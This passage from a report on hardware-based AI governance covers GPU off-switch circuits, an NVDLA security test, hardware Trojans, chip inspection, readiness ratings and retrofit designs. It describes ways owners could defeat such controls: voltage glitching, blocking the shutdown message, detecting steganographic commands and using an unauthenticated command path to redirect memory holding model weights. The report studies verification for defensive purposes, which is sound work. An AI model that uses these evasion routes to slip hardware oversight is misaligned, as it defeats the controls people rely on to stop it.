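which is easily fast enough. One part per million of an H100's 80 billion transistors would be 80,000 transistors. Ansari doubts that Petrie's security blocks, at 40,000 transistors each, leave enough room for defences against power measurements and voltage glitches. The same question applies here, because a module that an owner can glitch is of little use however small it is.

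The abstract reports no FPGA prototype, layout or manufactured chip, so nobody has measured the circuit's area or delay in silicon. In the thesis, an outside monitor decides when to stop an AI system, and the circuit only carries out that decision. The authentication method uses a single shared secret, so each chip has to store a key that could also create valid messages, and somebody would have to provision and protect those keys.

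Delivering the message that switches off the GPU is the hardest part, because the owner could block it. Forzani tried hiding the message in ordinary-looking sentences that only a language model could decode. He found that software can recognise the sentences as unnatural, and that the decoding program behaves differently from normal inference. The expiring licences described earlier avoid this problem.

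### Checking the circuit that does the checking

Open code lets outsiders look for mistakes in a design. In *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026), Hasan, Hasan and colleagues at the University of Florida did this with NVDLA, an accelerator design that NVIDIA has published. They examined the module that receives configuration commands and passes them to the rest of the accelerator. Each command has 50 bits: two control bits, a 16-bit address and 32 bits of data. None of the bits identifies the sender or shows what the sender is allowed to do.

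The researchers used language models to help plan 31 test requests, then sent them to the module in simulation. Without checking for permission, the module passed 30 of them to the parts they addressed, including parts that control access to memory. It also accepted the remaining request, which went to an unused address. In a finished chip, an unauthorised sender who could reach this module might redirect memory that holds a model's weights.

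Hasan and colleagues tested only the one module, and they don't claim that any product is vulnerable, since another circuit may check permissions before a command reaches it. The module does exactly what its code describes, so it would pass a test of whether commands reach the right address. A product could be vulnerable if the engineers who wrote the module expected permissions to be checked elsewhere, and the engineers who used it assumed that the module checked them. An auditor of a guarantee processor would have to look for such gaps at every connection between its parts. The researchers suggest blocking unauthorised commands before they reach the module, or adding the sender's identity to each command so that the module can check it.

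Sabotage is harder to find than a mistake because the saboteur chooses where to hide it. Engineers call a malicious hidden circuit a hardware Trojan. Help Net Security puts the chance of accidentally triggering the Trojan with a three-byte trigger described earlier at about six in a hundred million per cycle, low enough for routine testing to miss the Trojan.

A longer test would trigger this Trojan. Three bytes have 2^24 possible values, so random data would set it off about once in 17 million cycles, or some 600,000 times in ten trillion. But a saboteur could just as easily choose a 16-byte sequence, which has 2^128 possible values, and no practical amount of random testing would be likely to find it. Formal checks can instead determine whether any possible input lets the key influence an output that should be independent of it. The engineer has to think of every output through which the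 key might leak, though, including the timing and power use that RTL code doesn't describe.

A manufactured chip may not match its RTL code, even if the code is perfect. Somebody could alter the circuit during synthesis, in the layout file or at the foundry. Ansari considers this kind of supply-chain attack a more serious threat from states than probing or editing individual chips, because one change can affect an entire production run.

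To compare a chip with its design, a laboratory can remove the layers one at a time, photograph each with an electron microscope and match the pictures to the layout. This destroys the chip and requires the layout, which an open-source project may not be free to publish. Some changes are also very hard to see. In 2013 Georg Becker and colleagues showed that a foundry could sabotage a random-number generator by changing only the chemical treatment of some transistors, without altering the shape of any wire. A year later, other researchers showed that a microscope can reveal such changes, but only if the laboratory looks for them specifically.

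The number of chips an inspector must destroy depends on the attack. If someone altered the masks, every chip has the change and a single sample could reveal it. If someone replaced one in every 1,000 chips with an altered one, destroying 300 randomly chosen chips would give only a 26% chance of finding one, by the sampling formula used earlier for replies. A 95% chance would require destroying about 3,000 chips, worth $90 million at $30,000 each.

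Inspectors can't take apart the chips that will go into the data centre, so they need a chain of custody linking the samples they destroy to the chips in use. Two rival states could each choose chips at random from the same batch, take some apart in their own laboratories and seal the others into servers, so that neither has to trust the other's inspection.

### How ready the mechanisms are

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for governing AI through hardware. The ratings are adapted from technology readiness levels (TRLs), a common engineering scale that runs from 1 (a basic idea) to 9 (a proven system).

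| Rating | TRL | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 7–9 | Cloud billing records, rough power monitoring, physical inspection, export controls |
| Near-term | 4–6 | Location checks by signal delay, chip registers, attestation with commercial TEEs |
| Requires research and development | 2–3 | On-chip metering, proof of training, guarantee processors, hardware off-switches |
| Speculative | 1 | Training runs that need cryptographic approval from several states |

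The ratings come from a review of the literature since 2022, not from hardware tests. Ansari rated each mechanism by its most advanced publicly documented version and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. Several mechanisms have two ratings because a simple version is ready but a secure one isn't. The top category, "currently deployable", includes functional prototypes as well as products on sale, so a mechanism in it may still need years of engineering.

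Still, most of the deployable mechanisms are administrative, and the ones that a treaty between rivals would need most are in the third category. Forzani's RTL doesn't change the rating for off-switches, because it hasn't been made into a physical device. But location checks may deserve a higher rating now that a basic prototype works on the H100.

One of Ansari's reasons for doubting attestation on accelerators is out of date. Ansari states, citing an earlier report by Petrie and colleagues, that confidential computing on GPUs does not yet support workloads that use several GPUs. Both Hopper and Blackwell support such workloads within a server, as described earlier. Ansari's broader concern about frontier training is still valid, because the largest runs span many servers.

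Ansari repeats an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip metering, and that deploying it widely enough would take another 4 years. If the work had started when Ansari's paper appeared, it would finish 5.5 to 8 years later, between late 2031 and early 2034.

Petrie and Aarne reach a similar range with a different method. They allow 1 to 4 years to add a circuit to all the leading accelerator designs. Using data from Epoch AI, a research institute, they estimate that older accelerators would stop being useful for the most advanced AI development 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new generation appears, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Aarne worked on both estimates, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. OpenTitan took five years, which suggests that the short end of the 1 to 4 year range is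 optimistic for a new security design, although a chip maker in a hurry could move faster than an open-source coalition.

Both estimates start when the chip makers begin work and depend on those companies cooperating. Ansari warns that delay could also make a new circuit harder to require. A few companies make nearly all advanced chips today, so a small group of governments could require the circuit in all of them. That opportunity may disappear if other countries learn to make comparable chips before the circuit is ready.

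### Retrofits and new silicon

Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs, the designs with a guarantee processor, to be ready for large-scale use by 2027 because companies planned to build enormous data centres between 2025 and 2030. New silicon could not meet that date, since even their shortest estimate, counted from their April 2025 report, ends in late 2028. They therefore also considered ways to modify existing accelerators.

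| Approach | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| New firmware | The fastest of the three, with no new parts | The manufacturer must sign it, and the chip's existing protections limit its security |
| Added component and enclosure | Works on chips already in use, perhaps without the accelerator maker's help | An attacker may separate the component from the accelerator |
| Circuit inside a new accelerator | The best access to data, and signals that are hard to tamper with | Years of work by the manufacturer, and no effect on existing chips |

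Firmware suits tasks that the chip can already do, such as signing a reply to a location check. It would be a poor basis for a treaty because of the voltage glitches described earlier. Auditors would also struggle to confirm what new firmware does on a chip whose design is secret.

An added component could go into a spare slot. Petrie and Aarne note that each tray of an NVL72 rack has eight slots for storage drives, some of which may be empty. The component could instead replace a part the server already needs, such as the network card or the management controller. A server would not work without a network card, so an owner would find it harder to remove than a device in a spare slot. In either place, the component would still have the limited view of the accelerator's data described earlier.

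The enclosure has to make up for the weak link between the component and the accelerator. For a claim about past work, a seal that reveals tampering may be enough, because inspectors can discover the break later. A promise about future work needs stronger protection, because an owner who no longer cares about exposure could open the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne would have it permanently disable the accelerator if this happened. A false alarm from a faulty sensor could then destroy an accelerator worth tens of thousands of dollars.

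Fitting the devices would be a large but manageable job. Suppose a team needs two hours to modify and seal a server with eight accelerators. At the 1,250-server site in the earlier example, ten teams would need 250 working hours each, or a little over six weeks. The custody problem would remain, because the inspected state would have had the chips until the devices were fitted.

With new silicon, the guarantee processor can share a mask with the accelerator. This removes a risk of any retrofit, that someone diverts accelerators from the factory before another company adds the processor. But auditing the processor is harder, because it is part of a chip full of trade secrets. Petrie and Aarne suggest keeping it in a separate block, so that the maker could publish that block without revealing the rest.

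They suggest that owners would accept an added cost of roughly 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if a regulation required it and 20% with strong support from top leadership. For a $30,000 accelerator, those limits are $300–600, $1,500 and $6,000. A small security processor could fit within the lowest limit, but an enclosure that resists tampering by a state's laboratory and still lets enough heat out may not.

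Ansari recommends adapted performance counters for domestic regulation and enclosed guarantee processors for international verification. A government could begin with the counters while engineers develop the processors.
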